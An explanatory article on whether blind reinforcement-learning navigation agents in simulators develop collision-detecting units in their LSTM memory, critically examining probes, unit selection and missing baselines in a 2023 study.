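# Collision-detection neurons in trained navigation agents

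## What a collision neuron would be

A collision-detection neuron is a single number inside a trained neural network that changes when the agent the network controls has just run into something. Neural networks compute with long lists of numbers, and a neuron, or unit, is one position in such a list rather than a biological cell. Researchers can follow its value over time. The term comes from research on navigation agents, programs that learn by trial and error to find their way through simulated buildings. *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023) reported such neurons in agents that had no camera, no sense of touch and no collision sensor.

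### The agent and its tasks

A navigation agent runs in a loop. At each step, the simulator supplies an observation. The agent's trained network, called the policy, combines the observation with a memory of earlier steps, updates that memory, and outputs a probability for each available action. The program then picks an action, and the simulator carries it out and supplies the next observation.

A sighted agent's observations include a camera image, while a blind agent senses only its own position and heading. The network that Wijmans and colleagues trained receives the goal's coordinates, the agent's position and heading relative to its starting point, and the agent's last action. It chooses among four actions: move forward 0.25 metres, turn left 10 degrees, turn right 10 degrees, or stop.

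What happens in a collision depends on the simulator. In Habitat, which the blind-agent study used, an agent that hits an obstacle slides along it unless the experimenter switches sliding off, as *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019) documents. With sliding off, the agent stops, and this is now the common setting according to *What does really matter in image goal navigation?* (2025). In AI2-THOR, another simulator, a forward move into a wall fails, and the Allen Institute for AI's *environment state* documentation lists a flag that shows whether the last action succeeded. Researchers get their collision records from simulator data of this kind, which the agent does not necessarily receive.

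Nobody programs the route-finding. In reinforcement learning the agent gets a numerical reward after each action, and training adjusts the network so that actions followed by more reward than expected become more likely. The blind agent's reward is

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 2.5 \cdot S & \text{if the action is stop} \\ -\Delta d - 0.001 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $S$ is 1 for a successful stop and 0 for any other, and $\Delta d$ is the change in the shortest walkable distance to the goal. A free step straight along the best route shortens that distance by 0.25 metres and earns 0.249. A forward move that a wall blocks completely earns −0.001. So the formula has no term for collisions: a bump costs the agent a wasted step and a delay in whatever reward comes later. If a unit that marks collisions appears anyway, the reward did not ask for it directly. Nor can the agent read a bump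 off a disappointing reward, because the reward is not among the network's inputs.

*On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (Anderson, Chang and colleagues, 2018) gave two recurring tasks in this research their usual names. In PointGoal navigation, the agent must reach given coordinates. Clutter makes this otherwise trivial task hard. In ObjectGoal navigation, the agent must find an object of a named kind, such as a refrigerator, so it needs some prior knowledge of what refrigerators look like and where people keep them. Experimenters usually test agents on both tasks in buildings they have never entered.

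An episode succeeds only if the agent issues the stop action close enough to the goal. The threshold is 0.2 metres for the blind agents and 0.36 metres in *Is Mapping Necessary for Realistic PointGoal Navigation?* (2022). For ObjectGoal, Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues (2020), in *ObjectNav Revisited*, recommended requiring the agent to stop within about a metre of the object's surface, where it can see the object or could see it by turning its camera.

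The standard score, success weighted by path length or SPL, also takes account of detours. Over $N$ episodes,

$$\text{SPL} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i \cdot \frac{d_i}{\max(d_i,\, l_i)}$$

where $d_i$ is the length of the shortest path from start to goal and $l_i$ the length of the path the agent took. An agent that always arrives but walks twice as far as necessary scores 0.5, and one that does so in half its episodes and fails in the rest scores 0.25. The yardstick is a demanding one. The shortest path presupposes an agent that already knows where the goal is, an objection that *StopWatch* (2026) raises for ObjectGoal. A blind agent does know its goal's coordinates, but it does not know where the walls are, and feeling its way around them will cost it points however sensibly it goes about it.

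SPL can miss collisions because it counts metres travelled. Batra and colleagues point out that turning on the spot therefore doesn't lower the score, and by the same logic, pushing against a wall without moving doesn't either. An agent could collide far more often with little change in its score. Anderson and colleagues suggested counting contacts with obstacles separately.

### Memory: the LSTM and the GRU

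A blind agent's current position and heading don't show whether it has just hit a wall. To detect a blocked move, the network has to compare the agent's current position with its earlier one, which is available only from memory. That memory is the recurrent state, a vector of numbers that the network carries from one step to the next.

The blind agents use a long short-term memory network, or LSTM. An LSTM carries two vectors, a cell state $c$ and a hidden state $h$. Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, write its update as

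$$c_t = f \odot c_{t-1} + i \odot g, \qquad h_t = o \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying two vectors position by position. The vector $g$ holds proposed new content, with values between −1 and 1. The other three are gates, with values between 0 and 1: the forget gate $f$ sets how much of the old cell state survives, the input gate $i$ how much new content enters, and the output gate $o$ how much of the cell shows in the hidden state. The network computes all four from the current input and the previous hidden state, using weights it learned in training. In a stack of LSTM layers, as PyTorch's *LSTM* documentation sets out, each higher layer takes the hidden state of the layer below as its input.

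Suppose a cell's value is 0 when the agent hits a wall. If $i$ and $g$ both go to 1, the value rises to 1, and the forget gate $f$ then determines how long it lasts. If $f$ is 0 on the next step, the value returns to 0, so the cell marks only a collision that has just happened. If $f$ stays at 0.9, the value fades to about 0.35 after ten steps and roughly indicates how recent the collision was. If $f$ stays at 1, the value persists, and the cell records that the agent has hit something at some point in the episode. In any of these cases, if the output gate is at 0, the signal doesn't appear in the hidden state $h$, and a researcher who recorded only $h$ would miss it.

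A gated recurrent unit (GRU) carries one vector $h$, with no separate cell state. A single update gate $z$ sets how much of the old value is replaced by proposed new content $\tilde h_t$, so that $h_t = (1-z)\odot h_{t-1} + z \odot \tilde h_t$. The unit therefore cannot set how much it keeps independently of how much it adds, and its whole state is exposed to the rest of the network at every step, as Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014) explain in *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling*.

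### Probes

The usual way to find out whether a memory contains some fact is to train a probe, a small classifier that takes the network's internal activity as input and predicts the fact. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews the method, which grew up in language research. For collisions it goes like this. Researchers run the trained agent through many episodes and save its recurrent state $s_t$ at every step, along with the simulator's record of whether the previous action ended in a collision. They freeze the agent's network and fit the probe to part of the data. Then they measure how often it is right on the rest. The simplest probe is linear:

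$$p(\text{collision}) = \sigma(w \cdot s_t + b)$$

Here $w$ gives each unit a weight, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ squeezes the total into a probability.

A probe's accuracy means little without a baseline. If one step in ten ends in a collision, a probe that always predicts "no collision" is right 90% of the time. Belinkov also describes comparisons with a probe trained on a randomised version of the network, since even random features can carry a good deal of information about the input. Another comparison uses shuffled labels, which a probe can fit only by memorising.

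Even a probe that beats every baseline does not show that the agent uses the information the probe found, because the agent was trained without the probe and does not depend on it. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) distinguish several claims that people often conflate when they use the word "representation": that an internal state carries information, that the information is useful for the agent's goals, that it is in a format other parts of the system could readily process, and that those parts do use it. A good linear probe supports the claim about information and, because a linear readout is so simple, the claim about format. It also does not show whether any single neuron carries the information, because $w$ may spread its weight over thousands of neurons.

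### Contact and obstacle ahead

"Collision detection" can refer to two signals. A contact signal is activity showing that the last action ended in a collision. An obstacle-ahead signal is activity showing that the space in front is blocked, whether or not the agent has touched anything. The two often occur together, which makes them easy to confuse.

| Moment | Contact | Obstacle ahead |
|---|---|---|
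| Walking down an open corridor | off | off |
| Facing a wall, not yet touching it | off | on |
| Just after pushing forward into the wall | on | on |
| Just after clipping a door frame and sliding past it | on | off |

An agent's information about obstacles and its record of collisions also have different origins. A camera can reveal an obstacle before contact, so a sighted agent that steers well may have little use for a record of collisions. A blind agent in an unfamiliar building first learns of a wall by hitting it, and it can remember that the way is blocked only after that. In *What do navigation agents learn about their environment?*, Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues (2022) used separate labels for collisions and for whether places around the agent were reachable. Many studies test for only one of the two, and a positive or negative result for one does not settle whether the agent has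 the other.

### Five tests for a collision neuron

A unit counts as a collision neuron if it responds selectively to contact, is enough on its own to detect contact, does more than track something correlated with contact, works in new buildings, and affects what the agent does when it is changed. Neuroscientists and interpretability researchers have worked out most of what these tests require for other cases. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2024) classifies the evidence that brain activity represents something. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) examines what a claim about one neuron in a language model commits its author to.

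**Selectivity.** The unit's activity after a contact should differ from its activity in every other situation. By Huang and colleagues' strict standard, the neuron should be active on "all and only" the cases its label covers. The "only" is easy to neglect when collisions are rare. Suppose 500 of 10,000 steps end in contact, and an imagined unit 41 is active after 480 of those (96%) and after 475 of the others (5%). About half of its activations then follow steps without contact. Common summary scores can hide this. According to *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), neither the difference in mean activity nor the AUC (the chance that a random positive case has higher activity than a random negative one) is reliable alone.

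**Sufficiency.** The unit's activity alone should reveal contact about as well as the whole memory does. Pohl and colleagues express a related quantity, sensitivity, as $I(s;r)/H(s)$, where $s$ is the fact in question, $r$ is the activity, $H(s)$ is the uncertainty about the fact, and $I(s;r)$ is how much of that uncertainty the activity removes. The ratio is 1 when the activity fully determines the fact. If unit 41 responds only to collisions that happen while the agent faces north, it can be perfectly selective and still miss most collisions. Three more units might cover the other directions, in which case the four would encode collisions together and none of them would be a collision neuron.

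A collision neuron must do more than correlate with collisions. The last action is the obvious confound, because contacts normally follow forward moves and not turns on the spot. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps, 60 of them forward moves, and 12 of those end in contact. If unit 41 is active after every forward move, it is active after all 12 contacts but only 48 of the other 88 steps, which looks like a preference for collisions. Holding the action fixed removes this confound. Pohl and colleagues give the example of a brain response that seems to track the ripeness of apples when ripe apples happen to be red. If the response is only to colour, it will not differ between ripe and unripe apples of the same colour. Likewise, unit 41 is active after both blocked and free forward moves, so it carries no information about contact beyond the action itself.

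Standing still is also a confound, since the agent's position stays the same after a turn, just as it does after a fully blocked move. A blind agent can detect contact only from the combination of a forward action and a smaller change in position than that action should have produced. A unit must respond to the combination, not just to one part of it, to count as a contact detector. Such a unit is as good a contact detector as a blind agent can have, at least when the agent's sensors and movements are free of error.

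**New buildings.** The unit should still signal collisions in buildings that were not used to train the agent or to choose the unit. The data has to be split by building rather than by step, because neighbouring steps in one corridor are nearly identical and a split by step would put some of them on each side. Unit 41 would fail this test if it had learned to respond to one set of coordinates where a wall stood in the training building.

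**Effect on behaviour.** The first four tests are observational, so a unit could pass all of them even if the policy never uses it. Showing that the policy uses the unit requires an intervention that changes only that unit. The most common is ablation, which fixes the unit at a constant value such as its average. Huang and colleagues prefer a swap, in which the experimenter gives the unit the value it had on a different input and checks whether the behaviour changes to match. If unit 41 is a working collision detector, copying in its value from a blocked step should make an agent in a clear corridor act as though it had hit something, and ablating it should make an agent push at a wall for longer than usual.

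The prediction has to be this specific because damage to almost any important unit can lower SPL. Ablating randomly chosen units for comparison also helps. A null result is harder to interpret. If the agent still turns away from walls after unit 41 is silenced, the policy may never have relied on that unit, or other units may encode the same information. Distinguishing these possibilities requires silencing the likely duplicates as well.

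## A blind agent's memory records its collisions

Wijmans and colleagues trained blind agents to find out whether a navigation agent builds a map of a building without being explicitly trained to. They removed every sense except a reading of position and heading, so that nothing else could substitute for a map. Collisions became part of the study because such an agent can find a wall only by walking into it.

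### The agent and its training

The agent's simulated body is an upright cylinder, 0.2 metres across and 1.5 metres tall. Its network receives five inputs: the goal's coordinates, the agent's position, its heading, its last action, and its distance to the goal, capped at half a metre. The researchers added the capped distance because the agent otherwise failed to learn when to stop. The network converts each input into 32 numbers and passes the resulting 160 to an LSTM.

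The LSTM has three layers of 512 cells. Each layer has a hidden state and a cell state, so the whole memory is 3 × 2 × 512 = 3,072 numbers. A final layer turns the LSTM's output into probabilities for the four actions and an estimate of future reward, which is used only in training. The design has no grid, no mapping module and no side task such as predicting position. The memory resets at the start of each episode.

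Training used DD-PPO, a version of the common reinforcement-learning method PPO that spreads the work over many processors. Sixteen processors each ran 16 copies of the agent for 256 steps, for a total of 65,536 steps between network updates. Training lasted about 2 billion steps, or some 30,000 updates, in digital replicas of real buildings, 411 from the Gibson collection and 72 from Matterport3D. Each step of delay reduced the value of later reward by 1%, so a collision that wasted a step lowered the agent's total reward by slightly more than the 0.001 penalty in the reward formula.

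Each episode has its own coordinate system, set by where the agent starts and which way it faces at the start, so the same wall has different coordinates each time. The agent therefore can't learn that a wall is at particular coordinates, however often it returns to a training building.

The test took place in 18 Matterport3D buildings the agent had never entered, with 56 episodes in each. The shortest routes ran from 1.2 to 30 metres and were always at least 10% longer than the straight line to the goal, which ruled out episodes an agent could finish by walking straight ahead. The agent had up to 2,000 steps per episode and reached the goal in 95.1% of them, with an SPL (success weighted by path length) of 62.9 out of 100. Dividing the SPL by the success rate gives an average path efficiency of about 66% in the episodes where it succeeded.

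The researchers compare this with an agent that had a depth camera and was trained on a larger set of buildings. It succeeded in 94.0% of episodes with an SPL of 83.0. The sighted agent took shorter routes than the blind one but reached its goal about as often. The results surprised Wijmans, who recalled in Georgia Tech's *Like Humans and Animals, AI Agents Find Their Way Through Memory* (2023) that "my first gut instinct was that we had done something wrong".

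### Inferring a collision from position

Wijmans and colleagues explain how an agent could detect a collision without a sensor for it. If the agent tries to move forward and its movement is atypical, it has probably hit something. The simulated sensor measures the change in position at each step, but the software adds these changes up and gives the network only the resulting position. The network therefore has to compute the movement from successive positions.

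Suppose the agent is at (2.000, 1.000), in metres, with a heading of 30° from the x-axis, and its next action is a forward move. A free step of 0.25 metres should shift it by

$$\Delta x = 0.25\cos 30^\circ \approx 0.217, \qquad \Delta y = 0.25\sin 30^\circ = 0.125$$

and so bring it to (2.217, 1.125). Here is what the next observation might contain:

| What happened | Last action | New position | Distance moved | Collision |
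|---|---|---|---|---|
| The way was clear | forward | (2.217, 1.125) | 0.250 m | no |
| A wall stopped the agent | forward | (2.000, 1.000) | 0 m | yes |
| It slid along a wall parallel to the y-axis | forward | (2.000, 1.125) | 0.125 m | yes |
| It slid along a wall parallel to the x-axis | forward | (2.217, 1.000) | 0.217 m | yes |
| It turned on the spot instead | turn | (2.000, 1.000) | 0 m | no |

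Nothing about the position (2.000, 1.125) marks it as the result of a collision. But with the old position from memory, and the last action and the heading (which a forward move leaves unchanged) from its inputs, the network could compute how far the agent fell short in the direction it was facing:

$$\text{shortfall} = 0.25 - (\Delta x\cos\theta + \Delta y\sin\theta)$$

This is 0 for the free step, 0.25 for the full stop, and about 0.19 and 0.06 for the two slides. The network could also ignore the heading and check only whether the distance moved was less than 0.25 metres. Nobody has traced which of these calculations, if either, the trained network performs.

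The slides matter because Habitat counts them as collisions. Pham, Luong and Le (2026), in *Successful but Unsafe*, describe the rule. Habitat keeps a mesh of the floor area where the agent's body fits, and it flags a collision when that mesh shortens a requested move. In symbols, with $p$ the starting position, $p^\star$ the requested one and $p'$ the one the agent actually reaches, the flag goes up when

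$$\|p'-p\|^2 + 10^{-5} < \|p^\star-p\|^2$$

The simulator's source code makes the same comparison in Meta's *object_controls.py*. A comment there explains that the code uses distance because, on stairs, the mesh can adjust the agent's position without a collision. For a step of 0.25 metres, a shortfall of about 0.02 millimetres is enough to count as a collision, so the label covers light grazes as well as head-on bumps.

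A cruder rule, "I pushed forward and did not move", would detect only full stops. Pham and colleagues tried such a rule on six sighted agents that follow written directions. With sliding switched on, the rule classified as collision-free 78% to 88% of the episodes in which Habitat had flagged a contact. An agent that slides along walls therefore needs to detect steps that are shorter than expected, not just full stops.

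The blind agent can make that judgement from very small differences because its sensor and movements have no noise. A real robot's position estimate drifts and its feet slip, so a short step is weaker evidence that it has hit something.

### The probe on the full memory

To test whether the memory contains this information, Wijmans and colleagues trained a linear probe on all 3,072 numbers in the memory. They ran the trained agent through episodes in the training buildings, collected 10 million samples, and picked 1 million at random. Each sample paired the memory at one step with a label for whether the previous action had ended in a collision. They rescaled each memory value to the same mean and spread, then trained the probe for 20 passes through the data. On 20,000 samples from the validation buildings, which the agent had not trained in, the probe was right 98% of the time.

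The probe's result concerns contact that has already happened, rather than an obstacle ahead, because of when the probe reads the memory. If $a_t$ is the action at step $t$, the probe reads the memory at step $t+1$, after the network has received the new position. By then the network has the information needed to detect a collision, since the new position is an input and the old position is remembered. Testing for an obstacle-ahead signal would have required giving the probe the memory from step $t$, before the agent moved. The contact signal still arrives in time to be useful, because the network also uses the memory at $t+1$ to choose its next action.

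Wijmans and colleagues conclude that the result "strongly suggests that the agent has learned a collision sensor". They then picked out ten units, out of 3,072, that carry most of the signal. These are the "collision-detection neurons" of the abstract. The probe on the full memory doesn't depend on that selection and is the more robust finding, but how robust it is depends on two comparisons that the researchers do not report.

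### Two missing comparisons

Interpreting the 98% accuracy requires knowing what share of steps end in a collision. The researchers compare the 98% with the 50% that random guessing would achieve, which is the right baseline only if collisions made up half of the test data. They describe the sampling only as random. When they trained a decoder to draw maps from the memory, they adjusted its training for the unequal numbers of open and blocked squares, but they describe no such adjustment for collisions.

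Pham and colleagues' figures give some idea of how far the baseline could move. They ran their six sighted agents in Habitat, also in Matterport3D buildings, and measured the share of steps that ended in a collision, averaged over episodes. With sliding on, the share was 4% to 8%, depending on the agent. With sliding off, it was 14% to 62%, because agents that got stuck kept pushing. A guesser that always answers "no collision" would be right about 92% to 96% of the time with sliding on and 38% to 86% with it off.

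A 2% error rate on 20,000 samples means 400 mistakes, but the share of collisions the probe could have missed depends on how common collisions were. If 4% of the samples were collisions, it could have missed up to 400 of 800, or half. If 30% were collisions, it could have missed up to 400 of 6,000, or one in fifteen.

The blind agent probably collides more often than agents with cameras do, since it finds walls by hitting them. It covers 89.1 metres on average in 1,000 steps, while 1,000 free forward moves would cover 250 metres, so at most about 356 of its steps can be free forward moves. The rest are turns or collisions in unknown proportion, which is consistent with a high collision rate but doesn't prove one. The probe is more accurate than always guessing "no collision" as long as collisions make up more than 2% of steps, which seems very likely for an agent that navigates by touch.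 It is much less clear how many of the collisions the probe detects.

The other missing comparison is a probe on an untrained network, which would help show whether the collision information was learned. An LSTM with random weights still mixes each new input with traces of earlier ones. If such a network were taken along the same paths, its 3,072 numbers would contain some information about the current position, the previous position and the last action. A linear probe trained on a million examples might extract a fair amount about collisions from those numbers. It might also fail, because a step is only 0.25 metres while the coordinates can run to tens of metres, and nothing in a random network would enlarge the small difference between successive positions.

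The researchers did use an untrained network as a control in another experiment. They gave a second blind agent the memory that the first had built up on its way to the goal, then set it the same journey. The second agent took shortcuts and reached an SPL of 85.0. With memories from an untrained network, it did no better than with a blank memory and scored about 13 points lower than with the trained one. Maps decoded from the trained memory overlapped the real floor plan by 32.5% on average, against 12.5% for the untrained network. These results make it plausible that training improves the collision signal too. They don't settle it, because recognising a collision on the last step is far simpler than storing a floor plan, so a random network is more likely to manage it. For agents with a depth camera, the untrained network's maps even had slightly higher overlap than the trained network's.

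Neither comparison appears in the material surrounding the study. The abstract of *Emergence of Intelligent Navigation Behavior in Embodied Agents from Massive-Scale Simulation* (Wijmans, 2022), a Georgia Tech thesis, covers the shortcuts and the decoded maps but does not mention collisions. The team released its code "for documentations purposes", according to the description reproduced in the *emergence-of-maps* listing on kandi, a software directory. Anyone who reran the agent could count the collisions and repeat the probe on random weights, which would take far less compute than the original training. Nobody appears to have published such a check or an independent replication of the 98% result.

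### Wall-following

The blind agent spends most of an episode close to a wall. Wijmans and colleagues found this odd at first, because the reward favours the quickest route and quick routes tend to stay clear of walls. They proposed that the agent stays close to walls because it can find obstacles only by bumping into them and the building is new to it.

To test the second, they trained agents in three buildings, each agent in only one, with coordinates that stayed the same across episodes. These agents learned where the walls were from the coordinates alone. They took almost perfect shortest paths, with an average SPL of 99 during training, and did not follow walls. In a new building they failed every time. The experiment had to change both the number of buildings and the coordinate system, because an agent in one building with coordinates that shifted every episode would still be unsure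 where it was in the building. So blindness alone does not produce wall-following, which looks like a response to not knowing the place.

The 98% probe was their test of the first cause. It shows that the agent registers contact, as it would have to if it felt its way along walls, but not that it steers by that signal. The same probe would have been useful on the single-building agents, which have much less need to know when they have hit something, but the researchers don't report one. If those agents' memories recorded collisions just as well, the signal might be a by-product of tracking position, whereas a weaker signal would suggest that training builds it up where it helps.

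Contact could help a blind agent follow a wall. Walking parallel to the wall doesn't reveal whether it is still there, so the agent has to turn and push towards it from time to time. If the agent is blocked, the wall continues, and if it moves freely, the wall has ended, perhaps at a doorway. The agent can distinguish these outcomes only by comparing its positions before and after the step.

Bug algorithms, a family of robot navigation methods that Lumelsky and Stepanov introduced in 1987, work in much this way and need only a sense of location. The robot heads straight for the goal until it hits an obstacle, follows the obstacle's edge to the left or right until it gets past, and then heads for the goal again. Choosing between left and right is the hard part. Wijmans and colleagues gave their version of the algorithm an oracle that always picked the better side. It reached the goal in every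 episode, but its SPL was 46.0, well below the blind agent's 62.9.

Even without an oracle, the trained agent took shorter routes than the Bug, although it failed in about one episode in twenty and the Bug never failed. Its method must involve more than bumping and following edges. It may have learned regularities from its 483 training buildings, such as how corridors run. The map decoder gives some support to this idea. When the agent had walked along one wall, the decoder often drew a second wall parallel to it, as in a corridor. But the decoder was itself trained on floor plans, so part of that knowledge may come from the decoder rather than the agent.

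Separate work by Pham and colleagues also suggests that a record of contact is useful. They built a simple add-on for sighted agents that records the position and heading of each failed forward move and stops the agent from trying that move again. A blind agent also has the position and heading needed to keep this record, although the add-on also uses depth images to spot obstacles and choose a way around them. With sliding off, the recorded spots accounted for 82% to 99% of the steps that ended in a collision, depending on the agent, and only one flagged step across all the runs turned out to be free. They tested this rule alone on one agent, and its success rate rose from 50.5% to 57.6%. These agents kept pushing at obstacles they had already hit even though they could see, and a blind agent without such a record would have even less to stop it from doing the same.

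### How far back the memory reaches

The probe covers only the action just taken, so an agent could pass it even if it forgot every collision a moment later. To see how much of the past the agent uses, Wijmans and colleagues limited its memory to the last $k$ observations. At each step they cleared the memory, fed in those $k$ observations in order, and let the network act on the resulting memory.

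With $k = 1$, the agent almost never reached the goal. It had its current position, heading and last action, but no earlier position to compare them with, so it could not have detected a collision. With sliding off, such an agent can get stuck. After a blocked push, its position and heading are unchanged and its last action was "forward". If it pushes again, the next observation is identical, and so are the probabilities from which it draws its next action. But a memoryless agent also lacks other information, including where it has been, so the failure doesn't show that it needed collision information in particular.

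Performance kept improving until $k$ reached about 1,000, half the maximum length of an episode. Two observations are in principle enough to recognise a collision, so most of the benefit must come from older information. That could include where the agent hit things earlier, but the experiment limits everything in the memory together and can't separate the effect of old collisions from that of old positions.

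The researchers note that the figure of 1,000 steps is imprecise, because the agent had trained with unlimited memory and cutting it short put the network in situations that training had not prepared it for. They also trained new agents with a fixed memory limit from the start. These did better than the original agent under the same limit, but even with 256 steps, the longest memory the researchers could feasibly train, they did worse than the agent with unlimited memory. The agent therefore does need a long memory, though the exact length is uncertain.

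The agent's memory reaches far back but is incomplete. Decoders trained to recover the agent's past positions made larger errors on excursions, stretches where the agent had gone out and come back in a rough loop. Of 216 episodes that the researchers labelled by hand, 62% contained at least one excursion, and the average excursion took 101 steps. Many of the agent's collisions may have happened on excursions, so the positions it remembers best may not be the ones where it learned most about the walls.

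Feng, Liang and colleagues (November 2026) tested directly whether an old collision can guide a later choice. In *Contact-Consistent Learning of Persistent Route Memory for Blind Legged Navigation*, they trained a four-legged robot to get through mazes without cameras or range sensors. The robot walks into a blocked branch, backs out, returns to the junction and has to choose again. Feng and colleagues cite the blind-agent study as the work closest to theirs, but they wrongly describe its agents as trained on collision signals and do not repeat its probe.

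Their robot stores what it has learned from contact in 32 numbers, which a GRU computes from readings of the joints, motors and body motion. In simulation, the researchers paired trials in which the robot reached the junction at the same position and speed but had earlier hit a wall in a different branch. In all 100 pairs, it chose according to its earlier collision. When they reset the 32 numbers, its choices fell to chance, at 49%. When they instead replaced the numbers with those from the other trial in the pair, the robot chose according to that trial's collision and walked into the branch that was blocked in its own. As the memory faded, accuracy fell from 70% after a 20-second delay to chance after 30 seconds.

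This shows that a blind machine can remember what it learned from a collision well after the impact and act on it. However, the robot learned to do so with help from a teacher network, which received a map of the walls the robot had touched and supplied target values for those 32 numbers at every training step. A similar robot without this dedicated store, whose controller read the GRU's memory directly, escaped from 57% of the harder dead ends, compared with 95% for the robot that had it. The agents in Habitat had no such teacher, and nobody has yet given them the same test at a junction.

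## How ten units were picked out, and what they show

The probe on the full memory has 3,072 weights, so its 98% accuracy could come from combining a little information from every unit. To test whether a few units would be enough, Wijmans and colleagues refitted the probe with a penalty that favours small sets of units and kept the ten with the largest weights. Those ten alone gave 96% accuracy.

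### The selection, step by step

As before, the researchers rescaled every dimension of the memory to the same mean and spread so that the probe's weights could be compared. Otherwise, a unit whose value varies by 0.01 would need a weight a hundred times as large as that of a unit that varies by 1 to change the prediction by the same amount. An LSTM's hidden and cell states can differ in scale in this way, because hidden state values stay between −1 and 1 while cell state values can grow well beyond that.

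They then fitted a logistic regression with an L1 penalty. Let $s_i$ be the rescaled memory in sample $i$, let $y_i$ be 1 if the last action ended in a collision and 0 if it did not, and let $p_i = \sigma(w \cdot s_i + b)$ be the probability that the probe gives to a collision. Fitting means finding the weights that minimise

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[y_i\log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\Big] + \lambda\sum_{j=1}^{3072}|w_j|$$

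The first part is small when the probe gives a high probability to what actually happened. The second part adds up the sizes of all the weights, ignoring sign, and multiplies the total by $\lambda$, which the researcher sets.

This charge drives many weights all the way to zero, because the saving from shrinking a weight is the same however small the weight already is. Cutting a weight from 0.1 to 0 saves $0.1\lambda$, exactly as much as cutting it from 2.1 to 2. Under a penalty on squared weights, the first cut would save only $0.01\lambda$ and the second $0.41\lambda$, so there would be almost nothing to gain from removing the last trace of a weak unit. Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, give the exact solution for a simpler case, linear regression with uncorrelated inputs, where statisticians call the L1 method the lasso:

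$$\hat w_j = \text{sign}(w_j^\circ)\cdot\max\left(|w_j^\circ| - \tfrac{\lambda}{2},\ 0\right)$$

Here $w_j^\circ$ is the weight without any penalty. With $\lambda = 2$, weights of 3, 1.2 and 0.8 become 2, 0.2 and 0. A squared penalty of strength 1 would halve the original weights to 1.5, 0.6 and 0.4, so none would become 0.

Wijmans and colleagues tried penalties from 0 to 1,000. At each setting, they ranked the dimensions by the absolute size of their weights and looked for the fewest top-ranked dimensions that kept 99% of that probe's performance. They chose the penalty that left the fewest dimensions without a substantial loss of accuracy.

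The 99% is relative to the penalised probe, not the original one. If ten units reach 96% accuracy, and that is at least 99% of the penalised probe's accuracy with all its dimensions, then the penalised probe's accuracy was at most about 97%. So the penalty caused roughly half or more of the drop from 98% to 96%, and discarding 3,062 dimensions caused the rest.

The number ten depends on that threshold as well as on the network, since a stricter threshold would probably have kept more units. The two-point drop in accuracy also doubles the errors, which matters a good deal if collisions are rare. If collisions make up only 4% of steps, always answering "no collision" would be as accurate as using the ten units.

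The figure of 3,072 counts each of the network's 1,536 LSTM cells twice, once in the cell state $c$ and once in the hidden state $h$. The two values rise and fall together while the cell's output gate stays open, so the ten "neurons" could be ten cells or as few as five. Wijmans and colleagues do not report which layers the ten come from, or how many are hidden-state values. These details matter because only the top layer's hidden state feeds the final layer that sets the action probabilities. A signal there can affect the next action directly, whereas a signal in a cell with a closed output gate cannot affect any action until the gate opens.

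### Four clusters

To see how the ten units encode collisions, the researchers used t-SNE, a method that plots high-dimensional points in two dimensions and tries to keep close neighbours close. They ran it on 20,000 samples and plotted 1,500. The points fell into four clusters, one for collisions, one for unobstructed forward moves, and two for turns. They concluded that the ten units "essentially predict *all* collisions and movement of the agent".

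The clusters also separate one turn from another, although the probe's labels only distinguished collisions from everything else. This extra structure comes from the last action, which the network receives as an input at every step. At least some of the ten units must carry information about that action, and a unit can receive a large weight in a collision probe for that reason alone.

An invented pair of units shows how far this could go:

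| Last step | Unit A | Unit B | A + B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Free forward move | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Left turn | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Right turn | −1 | −1 | −2 |

In a two-unit example, unit A only marks that the last action was a forward move, and unit B responds equally strongly to a left turn and a collision. A probe that adds their values and predicts a collision whenever the sum exceeds 1 is always correct. It gives both units the same large weight, and a plot of the two values shows four neat clusters, even though neither unit is a collision neuron. The real ten units may be nothing like this, but their joint accuracy and the shape of the plot would look the same if they were.

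One comparison in the plot provides stronger evidence. Collisions and free forward moves follow the same action, so if they form separate clusters, the ten units together must hold information about contact itself. There is no number for how cleanly these two groups separate.

### Comparing forward moves with forward moves

The confound of the last action can also inflate a probe's score. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 steps, of which 600 are forward moves, and 150 of those end in a collision. The rule "forward means collision" catches all 150 collisions. Of the 850 other steps it gets the 400 turns right and the 450 free forward moves wrong, which is 47.1%. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the two rates, is

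$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{150}{150} + \frac{400}{850}\right) \approx 73.5\%$$

The rule contains no information about contact, but it still scores 73.5%, well above the 50% expected by chance. Unit A in the table would get the same score. If 200 of the turns were to the left, unit B would get 88.2%.

The remedy, as for a single unit, is to hold the action fixed. On the 600 forward moves alone, unit A falls to 50%, while unit B rises to 100% because it distinguishes blocked forward moves from free ones. Unit B is still not a selective collision neuron, since it also responds to left turns, which only show up in the other 400 steps. The forward-only test therefore establishes whether a unit carries contact information, and the full set of steps shows what else it responds to.

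The last action can't plausibly explain the ten units' combined accuracy of 96%. A rule that uses only the last action must give the same answer for every forward move, so it gets either every collision or every free forward move wrong. It could reach 96% only if one of those two events made up 4% of steps or less, which is unlikely for an agent that finds walls by touch and still covers 89 metres in 1,000 steps. The confound does undermine inferences from the group to individual units, because any particular unit might be in the group because it encodes the last action.

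An accuracy of 96% also does not guarantee that the ten units do equally well on the difficult cases. In the invented example, 96% means 40 errors. If all 40 were on forward moves, accuracy on those moves would be 93.3%, compared with 75% for always answering "no collision", and the ten units could be missing as many as 40 of the 150 collisions.

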